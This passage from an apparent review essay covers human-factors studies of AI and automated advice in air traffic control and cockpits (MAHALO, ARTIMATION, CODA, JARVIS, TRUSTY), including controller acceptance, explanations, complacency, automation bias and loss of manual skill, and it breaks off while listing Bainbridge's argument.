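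Even *g* needs careful interpretation, because most conflicts have several safe solutions. A controller who rejects a sound advisory and resolves the conflict equally well by turning another aircraft has lost perhaps a few seconds, which hardly counts as disuse.

### Advice that resembles the controller's own solution

Controllers may reject advice because it differs from what they would have done. "Strategic conformance" is researchers' term for the match between how a tool appears to solve a problem and how the user would solve it. The tool may use quite different reasoning even when it recommends the same turn.

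In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues summarise an early test by Hilburn, Westin and Borst from the MUFASA project. Sixteen controllers solved a set of conflicts. Later they received what looked like computer advice, some of which was a disguised replay of their own earlier solutions. They accepted those advisories more often than the others, agreed with them more and responded faster. No working AI was involved, but all the advice seemed to come from the same machine, so the difference must have come from its content.

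The effect was less clear in another experiment, in which Westin and colleagues gave controllers advice based either on their own style or on a different controller's. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) reports that the controllers accepted 77.8% of the advisories in their own style and 66.7% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They may have rejected more than a fifth of the advice meant to match their own style because their habits vary, or because some people resist a solution when it comes from a computer. These figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

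### The MAHALO simulations

The European project MAHALO, which reported in 2022, then replaced the replays with machine learning. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, and 32 provided usable data. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six versions of each of six situations. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that ran the routine traffic, detected a conflict and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. They could accept the proposal, adjust it or change it to a climb or descent. The Swedish group could also reject it outright.

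The proposals came from three models. A personal model imitated the individual controller, a group model imitated the controllers as a whole, and an "optimised" model did not use their habits but computed a solution that kept aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes. The display also had three levels of detail. The lowest showed only the proposed path, the middle added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added text that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller worked through all nine combinations in two traffic situations, for 18 runs in all.

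Controllers did not consistently prefer personal advice. In one Italian situation, they agreed most with the optimised advice, and in the other they agreed with no source more than the others overall. In one Swedish situation, controllers preferred both personal and optimised advice to the group model's, and in the other they preferred personal and group advice to optimised advice. With the plainest display, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, even though the personal advice was modelled on them.

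The personal models probably did not match individual controllers closely. Six examples of each situation were too few to train a stable model for one person, and the researchers had to construct the personal advice themselves from patterns in the recordings. This was difficult because, although some controllers turned the same aircraft the same way every time, most varied which aircraft they moved, in which direction and by how much.

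The safety margin did predict how controllers responded. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart. In Sweden, it came later and aimed for more than 10 miles, about twice the minimum for trainee en-route controllers in the UK. Westin and colleagues split the controllers by how close their usual margin was to the proposed one, and those with a similar margin generally responded more favourably. In one Italian situation, with the fullest display, these controllers typically left the passing distance unchanged, while the others changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

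A controller who reduces a recommended 10-mile gap to seven miles has understood the advice, and probably regards it as safe but wasteful. That makes the disagreement look less like a problem of trust. MAHALO suggests letting controllers set their preferred margin and leaving the rest to the optimiser, which would need far less data than imitating a controller's whole style.

### What personalisation gains and what it gives up

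In later experiments described in the 2025 survey, Guleria and colleagues looked for a compromise between familiar and efficient advice. They trained models on individual controllers and then generated three types of advice: one close to the controller's habits, one that minimised flying time, and one in between. To find the middle option, they scored many possible solutions for familiarity and efficiency and added the two scores with adjustable weights. Controllers liked the familiar advice best and the compromise almost as much, but accepted the purely efficient advice less.

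The same group compared two controllers in detail. One was very consistent and accepted a colleague's solution only if it looked identical to the controller's own. The other had less radar experience and sometimes adopted a colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits other evidence that experienced controllers are more consistent and harder to persuade. Training models of these two controllers took more than 570 recorded conflicts, and the models could predict only heading changes, although other studies in the survey found that many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's altitude.

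The main argument for personalised advice is that it saves time. A controller can evaluate a proposal with little effort if they recognise it at once, but they have to analyse an unfamiliar one and replace it by hand if it proves unsuitable, so a tool adds work if controllers reject most of its advice.

The argument against personalising advice is that it makes the tool a poor second opinion. Suppose, for illustration, that a controller's first idea is wrong in 1 conflict in 50 and a tool's advice in 1 in 20. If the errors are independent, both are wrong in only 1 conflict in 1,000, so agreement between them is strong evidence. Now suppose the tool has learned from that controller and is wrong in half of the conflicts where the controller is. Both are then wrong in 1 conflict in 100, ten times as often, and the advice appears to confirm the controller's mistake. In the rule for when to check,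 personalisation lowers *d*, the chance that a check would catch an error, because the tool and the controller checking it tend to make the same mistakes.

The survey warns that a system designed to win acceptance could lead to over-trust, a risk it says researchers have not widely considered for air traffic control. It also raises the possibility of starting with advice closely tailored to each controller and shifting gradually towards the optimal, so that controllers trust the tool before it departs from their habits. That would probably raise acceptance, but controllers would have based their trust on a different kind of advice from what the tool later gives. Those who did not know about the shift would have no reason to check the advice more closely.

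### Do explanations help?

An AI tool could explain its advice when that advice conflicts with the controller's judgment. Many engineers and regulators expect explanations to make AI advice more acceptable.

In MAHALO, showing controllers more of the tool's reasoning had no overall effect on their responses, and if anything the trend was negative. The extra detail mostly concerned the passing distance. Controllers whose preferred margin was close to the tool's responded as well or better with the extra detail, while the others tended to like the advice less and alter it more. Westin and colleagues sensibly concluded that an explanation is meant to help the user decide whether the advice suits the situation, and that a user who understands the advice better may well reject it. Judging explanations by acceptance would therefore count one that exposes a poor solution as a failure.

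Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared explanations directly. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 people at ENAC, France's civil aviation school. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors and the rest former controllers, and ten were students about to start work at a control centre. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of routes, scores them on conflicts, length and number of instructions, and repeatedly recombines mostly the best ones. This AI technique does not learn from data.

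Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading to a conflict and then had up to a minute to study a proposed solution. They saw it in one of three forms:

- The "black box" showed the new routes and the instructions to give, with no reasons.
- The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe routes and red areas where routes led to conflicts.
- The storyboard set out the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and a version showing what to do if the controller delayed.

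They then drew the solution they would actually use and answered questions.

Participants understood the black box version, which gave no reasons, better than the storyboard, and found it more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. In the discussions afterwards, all 11 experts preferred it. They found it quick to read and similar to the displays they already knew, and some worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar. Students were more open to the other versions. Six of the ten favoured the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

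Stated trust and acceptance followed different patterns. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, but the three displays did not differ significantly in how much trust they produced. On a five-point scale, the black box had the highest average rating for wanting to use the tool in future (3.22) and the lowest for confidence in using it (2.89). People can evidently want a tool because it is quick and simple without having much confidence in it.

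The experts had practical reasons for caution as well as personal preferences. One said he would hesitate to accept a solution that was not his own because he might be unable to recover quickly if it went wrong. Experts tended to keep their own solution unless the tool offered a better one. Students gave both solutions equal weight and were more likely to doubt themselves when the tool disagreed with them. The published account describes no faulty advice, so the students' greater openness could reflect better use of a good tool or a readiness to follow a bad one.

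Several participants also said they would be more willing to accept advice in complex traffic or under a heavy workload, when help is most useful but they have the least time to check the advice.

### A follow-up with the opposite result

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the heat map and the black box again, apparently with data from the same 21 people, since the numbers, ages and jobs match. They combined answers to two questions, whether participants would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface, and found greater willingness with the heat map. Hurter and colleagues had combined answers to the same two questions but found the black box more acceptable.

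Both differences were only just significant (p = 0.033 in the earlier analysis and p = 0.048 in the later one). In the interviews that Cartocci and colleagues summarise, the experts still favoured the black box. Neither questionnaire result is strong evidence that heat maps make controllers more or less willing to use advice. Both papers report a larger difference between students and experts, with students welcoming the tool more.

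The follow-up also used scalp electrodes to estimate mental effort from brain activity. The estimate was slightly lower with the heat map for both experts and students. Cartocci and colleagues take this as evidence that the heat map made the advice easier to understand. It could also mean that people examined the advice less closely when it came with a convincing heat map. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by making some heat maps misleading and checking whether people catch the errors.

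### When controllers want a reason

By 2025 some researchers had begun to ask whether controllers wanted explanations at all. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries. The researchers described a busy sector in which an AI system proposes turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then went through 11 situations with the controllers, such as disagreeing with the advice or having to justify it to a supervisor.

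All eight controllers would accept advice that matched their own assessment. Seven wanted no explanation for it, and the eighth wanted one only on request. When they disagreed with the advice, they would more often reject it than accept it, and only half wanted to know the reasons for it. One controller saw little need for an explanation after rejecting an advisory, while another thought that an explanation could completely change a decision. Controllers most wanted explanations away from live traffic. All eight wanted them for writing reports and seven for talking to supervisors, although they ranked these among the least important purposes for their job. Six wanted them to learn from the AI or to understand why it had treated two similar conflicts differently.

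Five of the eight saw no need for explanations when they doubted whether to trust the system. One reasoned that someone who distrusts the system will also distrust its explanations. This suggests that explanations do little to reduce distrust and that the system first needs a record of good performance.

The controllers were answering questions about an imagined tool, so their answers show their preferences rather than their behaviour. The answers still help explain the earlier results, because controllers have no use for a heat map when they agree with the advice and no time for it when they are busy. But skipping the explanation whenever the advice looks right is risky, because an error that the controller and the tool share will also look right. If both had overlooked the same climbing aircraft, seven of these eight controllers would have gone ahead without asking for the reasons that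 might have revealed the mistake.

The content of an explanation matters as well as its timing. Fennedy and colleagues mention a separate ARTIMATION tool that predicted take-off delays and displayed which factors had increased or reduced each prediction. Controllers complained that the display did not show why those factors mattered operationally. An accurate account of how a model calculated a delay is little help to someone who needs to know whether the prediction accounts for a closed taxiway.

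Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) had already turned the MAHALO and ARTIMATION results into advice for designers in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. They recommend detailed explanations for planning and other work without time pressure, and for cases where the tool and the person disagree. They also want advice to arrive before the controller has settled on a solution, which would avoid some of the clashes between controller and tool that the ARTIMATION experts described. They add that a system need not be transparent as long as it is effective. That is reasonable for a tool that is always effective, but when a tool sometimes fails, the controller has to recognise the failures, and an instruction without an explanation gives little help with that.

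### Handing over whole flights

More recent trials go beyond single pieces of advice. CODA, another European project, developed an assistant that proposes to take over some of a controller's flights when it predicts that the controller will be overloaded. It bases this prediction on the traffic, upcoming tasks and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from brain activity.

*Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant with three modes. In the first, the assistant only monitors and informs. In the second, it recommends a transfer of work and waits for approval. In the third, it starts the transfer and tells the controller, who can veto it. The design leaves separation and conflict resolution to the controller.

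"Acceptance" means different things depending on whether the assistant needs the controller's approval to act or acts unless the controller vetoes it. Nothing changes if the controller misses a request for approval, but if the controller misses a notice in veto mode, the assistant takes over the work and the log looks the same as if the controller had deliberately agreed. A high acceptance rate in veto mode could therefore come from good judgment or from inattention.

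Four controllers tried a prototype AI in Madrid in March 2025, in live simulations with people playing the pilots. The AI handled some of the flights, which were marked with a yellow circle. Bonelli (2025), in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, reported better awareness of the situation, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak traffic. The controllers found the division of flights logical. Their mental workload did not change significantly, partly because they were still learning the system and partly because they had to keep watching the aircraft they had handed over. These results are preliminary because only four controllers took part. Bonelli describes no test in which the AI mishandled a flight, so we can't tell from the trial whether the controllers would have noticed.

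These controllers apparently still felt responsible for the flights they delegated and kept monitoring them. This is prudent with a new tool, but it uses up part of the time the tool is meant to save. If they stopped monitoring after a few months, their measured workload would fall, but the safety margin might not improve.

### JARVIS and TRUSTY

In March 2025, the JARVIS project compared two kinds of advice in a simulation with eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. The controllers separated traffic under three conditions. In one they had only a conflict detector. In another they also had resolution advice from a system trained on real controllers' decisions, and in the third the advice came from a method based on expert judgment.

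That comparison is unusually useful for judging whether learned systems are different. Kaliardos's argument implies that controllers should respond the same way to equally good advice from either source. SESAR, the European air traffic research partnership that runs the project, said after the sessions that it was too early to report results.

TRUSTY studied a different job, controlling small airfields remotely through cameras. In the final trial, also in March 2025, 17 experienced controllers handled traffic at Toulouse-Blagnac by radio while supervising a second airfield, Muret-Lherm, where AI picked out events from video and sound. CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, describes a prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and hazards on runways and detects worrying phrases in radio calls. It also monitors the controller's stress and alertness, eventually to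 adjust how much explanation it gives.

ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes the trial as a study of interaction and trust, and explicitly not of controllers' performance. But whether controllers rely on the event detector correctly is a question of performance. Even if controllers said they trusted it a great deal, the researchers would still need to know what happened when it missed a vehicle on the runway.

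### Advice in the cockpit

JARVIS has also built an assistant for pilots, intended for flights with only one pilot at the controls for some or all of the time. Test pilots flew with it in a simulator, and the researchers examined workload and situational awareness and asked the pilots how much they trusted it. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the team is still evaluating the data. The 2025 survey cites work by other researchers on explanations for pilots: an advisory system that Würfel and colleagues built with explanations to meet EASA's requirements for trustworthy AI, and a study by Ternus of how transparency affects users' trust in such a system.

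The controller experiments may be a poor guide to how pilots will respond. An en-route controller often has minutes to choose among several safe solutions, so personal style can affect the choice. A pilot who receives a collision-avoidance command has seconds to respond and is trained to follow it. Advice on where to divert after a technical fault is closer to the controller's case, since the pilot may have several acceptable airports and time to compare them. A pilot flying alone would be unable to discuss that advice with a colleague, which is one of the main checks that Procter and Rouncefield saw controllers use.

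### What a test of calibration would need

The MAHALO design could show how well controllers distinguish good advice from bad if one of the 18 advisories each controller saw were made faulty. The tool would then be right about 94% of the time, which is realistic for an imperfect assistant, and errors would be rare enough that participants would not come to expect them. The faulty advisory would have to look normal, as Hawk's unsafe clearances did. It might propose a turn that solves the displayed conflict but puts the aircraft in the path of another one a few minutes later.

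If 32 controllers each received one wrong advisory and all rejected it, the true rate at which such controllers accept bad advice could still be as high as 9%, at the 95% confidence level. The same result with eight participants would give an upper limit of about 31%, and with four, about 53%.

Researchers could insert more errors to get more reliable figures, but participants who saw a bad advisory every few minutes would soon check everything, and their vigilance would be a poor guide to how closely people check a tool that fails once a month. Researchers could instead keep errors rare and run the experiment for much longer or with many more people. But controllers are hard to recruit, as Cartocci and colleagues point out, and MAHALO's participants were available for three hours.

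## Over-reliance and loss of awareness

Several older experiments gave people a faulty assistant without telling them when it would fail. Most used conventional automation, and many tested students instead of pilots or controllers. They deal with three problems that are easy to confuse. Complacency means checking an assistant less than its reliability warrants. Automation bias means relying on the assistant's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and so repeating its errors or missing what it misses. Being out of the loop means having lost track of the situation because a system has been doing the work.

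### How three controllers miss the same conflict

Suppose a tool predicts the path of every aircraft in a sector and lists the pairs that may come too close. Flight A is climbing to 35,000 feet and has to pass through 33,000 feet, where flight B is cruising. Flight A is heavy and climbs more slowly than the tool assumes. The tool therefore predicts that A will be well above B when their paths cross and leaves the pair off the list, but they will actually be at the same height.

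A complacent controller knows from experience that the tool misjudges climbs and that she should check climbing aircraft every minute or two. But the tool has been right all morning and she is busy with arrivals on the other side of the sector, so she doesn't look at flight A for six minutes, even though its radar label shows the whole time that it is climbing slowly.

A controller with automation bias looks at the two aircraft while deciding whether to let A keep climbing. The labels show that A is lower than it should be by now. He sees that the pair isn't on the list and lets the climb continue. He looked in time and had the evidence in front of him, but he relied on the list instead.

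The controller who is out of the loop has a more capable tool, which also gives the routine instructions. After running the sector for 40 minutes, it shuts down with a clear warning. She starts scanning immediately and takes nothing for granted, but she doesn't know which aircraft are climbing, how far, or why. She needs three minutes to work that out, but the conflict is two minutes away.

A reminder to look at climbing aircraft would help the complacent controller but not the biased one, who did look. The biased controller would benefit from more scepticism. The controller who is out of the loop is already sceptical, but she lacks time. One problem often leads to another, because a controller who stops checking will eventually lose track of the traffic.

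### Complacency and steady automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They kept the aircraft on track and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored its systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

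After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation with varying reliability. When watching the systems was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varying. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them because the tracking and fuel tasks took their attention and nothing drew it back to the systems.

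High reliability alone does not explain the result, because some of the people with constant automation had the less reliable version, and the varying routine's average reliability lay between the two constant levels. The changes every ten minutes apparently kept people checking. That is awkward for designers, who naturally try to make a tool behave consistently.

The participants were doing an unfamiliar job on a desktop computer, with failures far more frequent than in any certified cockpit. But airline pilots also miss things. *Vigilance impossible* (Casner and Schooler, 2015) traced pilots' monitoring failures in a practical task to distraction and daydreaming, but also to diligence, because a pilot who is conscientiously dealing with one thing is not watching another.

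A tool can also cause this kind of distraction itself. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, tracked controllers' eye movements during their regular competence checks. They suggest that examining the pairs of aircraft a tool has flagged may leave controllers less time to look for conflicts themselves. A controller could then be busy for a whole shift without looking at a pair the tool has missed. Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015), in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, used a follow-up eye-tracking study of two conflict-detection tools to describe how controllers divide the work with each.

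### Pilots who acted on a false engine fire

Automation bias takes two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the assistant did not prompt them. In a commission error, a person acts on the assistant's wrong output even though other evidence contradicts it.

*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) tested airline pilots used to "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to do what they had set it to do. In one event, it displayed a message that an engine was on fire, and pilots shut the engine down even though its other indications were normal.

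A fire warning deserves a quick response, so following it at once can be sensible, as with a collision-avoidance command. But an engine fire usually leaves a few seconds to check the engine instruments, and shutting down a healthy engine is also dangerous. When explaining their decisions, the pilots tended to remember seeing other signs of a fire or similar fault that the simulator had not shown. Investigators who rely on interviews may therefore hear that a pilot cross-checked a warning when the pilot had not.

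The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation found afterwards. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

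*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* separated automation bias from ordinary inattention by giving people exactly the same events with and without an automated aid. Ordinary inattention would have produced similar misses in both groups, but the omission errors depended on the aid, and people without it did not miss those events in the same way. The aid modestly improved performance on all the events where it worked properly.

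### Controllers with an imperfect conflict aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, ran the experiments closest to the example of flights A and B. Fully qualified, experienced controllers worked in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose their own routes and share responsibility for separation, so controllers need help to foresee conflicts. In one experiment, a reliable conflict aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the other, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without any aid.

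This doesn't mean that controllers would be safer without the aid. Suppose, with invented figures, that unaided controllers detect 90% of conflicts, that an aid flags 95%, and that controllers with the aid detect everything it flags but only half of what it misses. In 1,000 conflicts:

| | Flagged by the aid (950) | Missed by the aid (50) | Total undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected by controllers without the aid | 95 | 5 | 100 |
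| Undetected by controllers with the aid | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The aid prevents 95 misses and causes 20. If *m* is the share of conflicts that people detect unaided and *b* is the share of the aid's misses that they still catch, the aid reduces the total number of undetected conflicts when the share it flags is greater than

**(*m* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).**

With these figures that is 80%. An aid that flagged only 70% of conflicts would leave 150 undetected, which is worse than having no aid, even though it was right most of the time. The calculation treats all conflicts as equally dangerous and equally hard to see. If the aid mostly misses conflicts that develop late, the 20 extra misses could matter more than 20 typical misses.

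Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, compared aids that missed conflicts with aids that raised false alarms. Some aircraft in their simulation manoeuvred freely and were not the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect. It tended to be worse with misses than with false alarms, though the difference was marginal. Such a difference would fit what is known about alerts, because a false alarm at least makes the controller look at a pair of aircraft.

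The controllers in that experiment were also more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable. They had apparently noticed its flaws, but their performance still suffered. Knowing that a tool makes mistakes is evidently not enough if users cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

### Losing track while a system does the work

A different problem appears when people who are out of the loop have to do the task themselves again. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, an older type of AI that applies rules written by people. When the system failed, the people who had been relying on it took longer to decide, and decisions suffered among those with the poorest awareness of the situation.

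The loss of awareness was smaller when people kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the change from active to passive processing, since people absorb less when they watch a decision than when they make it. However, their participants were not professionals and had no other tasks to do at the same time.

Pilots might be expected to use the time that automation saves to think ahead. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, tested this by asking pilots what was on their minds. Nine captains and nine first officers, with about 11,000 flying hours each on average, flew an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They had to cross one point at 16,000 feet and another at 6,000 feet and 250 knots. They could let the flight management system plan and manage the descent, or do the planning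 themselves and set each height and speed on a panel. Every two minutes, the experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more broadly, or about something else, such as dinner. The experiment collected 144 answers:

| | Task at hand | Flight more broadly | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| More automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Less automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
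| On course to meet the restriction | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Missing the restriction | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Hands off the automation's controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |
| Hands on the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |

The pilots with more automation thought ahead more, as its designers had hoped, and their minds did not wander more. About a fifth of the pilots' answers had nothing to do with the flight when the descent was going to plan, whichever level of automation they were using, but almost all their thoughts were on the flight when it was going wrong.

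This is partly reassuring, since pilots seemed to let their attention drift at good moments. But they can only judge those moments by how things appear, and the failures that matter most here are those in which everything appears normal. A pilot who wrongly believes that the automation is meeting a height restriction has no reason to turn their attention back to the flight.

The pilots chose their own level of automation. The percentages for the lower level rest on only 24 of the 144 answers, and pilots may have chosen that level when they expected trouble. Casner and Schooler also did not test the pilots' awareness, to avoid revealing the purpose of the experiment. They expect minds to wander more on long real flights than in a short, demanding test with an observer in the cockpit. They cite earlier work by Casner in which pilots using satellite navigation lost track of where they were,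 and a follow-up in which brief conversation about their position and destination reversed the effect. Putting the situation into words seems to keep a person aware of it with little effort.

### The trade-off between routine work and failure

An assistant that does more of the work is expected to help more while it functions but leave the user worse prepared when it stops. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

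Degrees of automation can be ranked using a model with four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An assistant counts as more automated if it takes on later stages or does more within a stage. A conflict detector covers the first two stages. Conflict-resolution software also covers the third, and the fourth if it sends the instruction to the aircraft.

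Within each experiment, the researchers compared this ranking with the ranking of the results, using a measure called Kendall's tau. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when there is no relationship. The averages were:

| As automation increased | Average tau | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 | 16 |
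| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Workload as people reported it | −0.24 | 12 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 | 11 |

Routine performance clearly improved with more automation. Performance after a breakdown got worse in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Results for workload and awareness varied considerably between experiments, and in some, more automation increased workload or improved awareness.

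The effect was largest in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In these, the average for routine performance rose to 0.68, and the average after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues prefer an explanation close to that of Endsley and Kiris. A controller who receives only a warning learns where the surrounding traffic is while working out which aircraft to move and where, whereas one who receives a finished solution can accept it without learning any of this.

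The figure of −0.90 has become an influential argument for keeping people involved in decisions, but it rests on limited evidence. Judging by the scores for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, with values of −0.82 and −1. Both came from a Berlin group that included two of the meta-analysis's authors. The researchers also found the pattern after the fact, while looking for factors that might explain differences between the experiments.

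Most participants across the whole analysis were students, and only three experiments used experts. The method also discards much of the data by counting any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so a small experiment with a real effect can score zero. Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment with controllers scored zero on every measure, although the controllers did better with a reliable aid and were worse at detecting one conflict when the aid was faulty.

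The analysis also treats complete breakdowns differently from wrong advice and missing alerts. "Performance after it broke down" refers to a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand, so it tests whether they were out of the loop. When people followed wrong advice or missed something because the automation gave no alert, the analysis counted the error as a loss of awareness, although it could equally have come from complacency or automation bias in a person who knew the situation well. The table is therefore better evidence about announced failures than about plausible wrong advice.

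### Does the trade-off hold for experts?

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the predictions with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators did realistic control tasks with different degrees of automation, and the predicted trade-off did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the support for it is weak wherever the work is complex. In an earlier commentary, they had already doubted whether ranking experiments in this way could support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness.

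Experts might well differ from students because they know how the plant or the traffic normally behaves, have procedures for a failure, and work with colleagues who may notice what they miss. A student who learned the task that morning can rely only on the display.

Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis replied. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue that the simulation's design, measures and results do not support so strong a conclusion. Their objection is reasonable in principle, because the theory predicts that extra automation will worsen operators' performance during a failure only if it had taken over some of their work in normal operation. Finding no difference in a small group of experts is also weak evidence that none exists, unless the experiment could have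 detected an effect of realistic size.

Members of the original team have since accepted that their analysis was limited by a shortage of real operators in complex settings. The dispute is therefore mostly about how far the effect extends beyond the laboratory. The two studies of controllers with imperfect conflict aids suggest that professional skill does not entirely remove the effect, at least when the aid keeps running and makes mistakes. However, Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers have a score of zero in the meta-analysis for performance after a complete breakdown, which is closer to the power-plant result.

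The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no ideal level of automation, although Endsley and Kiris's work had encouraged the idea that a medium level gives most of the benefits with few of the drawbacks. Each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk. Onnasch and colleagues advise designers to keep people choosing and carrying out at least some of the actions whenever manual takeover is a serious concern.

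### Complacency or sensible sampling?

A user who checks a very reliable tool only occasionally may be dividing attention correctly, and will still miss some failures. Calling this "complacency" makes it sound like a character flaw, and in an investigation the word can become a way of blaming the person who was there. The checking rule helps a user decide whether a single check is worth the time and attention it takes, but with a tool that runs all day, the user also needs to know how often to check.

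Suppose that a fault appears *f* times an hour on average, that each hour it goes unnoticed costs *w*, and that a check costs *C* and always finds a fault that is present. If the user checks every *T* hours, checking costs *C*/*T* per hour. A fault starts on average halfway between two checks and lasts *T*/2 hours until the next one, so faults cost *fwT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal, which gives

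***T* = √(2*C* / *fw*).**

If a check takes four seconds, a fault appears once in 50 hours, and each minute that the fault goes unnoticed adds a minute of extra work, the best interval between checks is 20 minutes. If the tool becomes 100 times as reliable, the best interval becomes ten times as long, or 200 minutes.

A user who checks every 20 minutes, as scheduled, will catch only one in ten faults that are visible for two minutes. Anyone who later reviews a missed fault will correctly see that the evidence was on the screen and the user did not look, but this doesn't show that the user checked too rarely. The right interval depends on the size of *w*, and may be seconds where the possible loss is a collision.

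A study can distinguish complacency from sensible sampling only if it measures where and how often people looked, as well as whether they caught the failure. It must then compare their checking with a standard that accounts for the tool's reliability, the consequences of a missed fault and the other work waiting. That standard should be based on what the person could have known. Someone who has seen 300 correct outputs and no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%, so checking as though the tool never failed would still be too little.

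By this test, the detection rates in the 1993 experiment suggest complacency but do not prove it. Participants with constant automation missed more failures, but the rates do not show how far their checking fell below what the situation required. The strongest evidence for real complacency comes from the participants with constantly poor automation, since frequent failures called for frequent checks. Comparing the same events with and without an aid proves that the aid changes behaviour, but not that the change was unreasonable.

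Eye tracking would help by showing where a controller looked, but she could look at an aircraft's label without taking it in. Researchers would also have to ask what she knew about the traffic, either afterwards or by pausing the simulation. If she never looked at a climbing aircraft, they would have to judge whether she should have. If she looked and could recall its height, but cleared it anyway because the conflict list was empty, the problem was automation bias, and looking more often would not have helped.

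### AI advice and what its trials leave untested

None of these experiments involved an assistant that learned from data. The JARVIS, TRUSTY and CODA trials of AI assistants do not fill that gap, because the published accounts describe no failure of the AI.

The three assistants carry different risks. TRUSTY's event detector gathers and analyses information while the controller is busy with another airfield, just as the 1993 participants were busy with tracking and fuel. Complacency is the obvious concern, because the controller gets no alert if the detector misses a vehicle on the runway. JARVIS recommends solutions, so automation bias is more of a risk. CODA's assistant takes over whole flights, a level of automation in the range where the meta-analysis found that people performed worst after a breakdown.

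Short trials would probably miss all three problems. In the 1993 experiment, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes of continuous use. Each conflict in the ARTIMATION study of explanations lasted under two minutes, including the time to study the solution. Participants in such a study have no time to get used to the tool and nothing else to look at.

The controllers in CODA's Madrid simulations probably remained aware of the traffic, since they kept watching the flights they had handed over to the assistant. A harder test would let controllers work with the assistant for several weeks, until they no longer closely watched the flights it handled, and then return all of those flights to them at once during a busy period. Researchers could measure how long each controller took to name the aircraft that were climbing or descending, and compare that with the time left before the first conflict.

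## Why the human fallback must keep manual skills

A controller who suddenly has to take all her flights back from the assistant must find out where they are going and then keep them apart herself. She can recover her awareness of the traffic in a few minutes, but if she has lost the skill of separating aircraft unaided, she won't get it back during that shift.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of this problem comes from the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from the cockpit, and all the systems she discussed were conventional. Her argument has six steps:

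1. The automation will sometimes fail.
2. When it fails, a person has to take over.
3. Taking over requires skills that the person's job no longer exercises.
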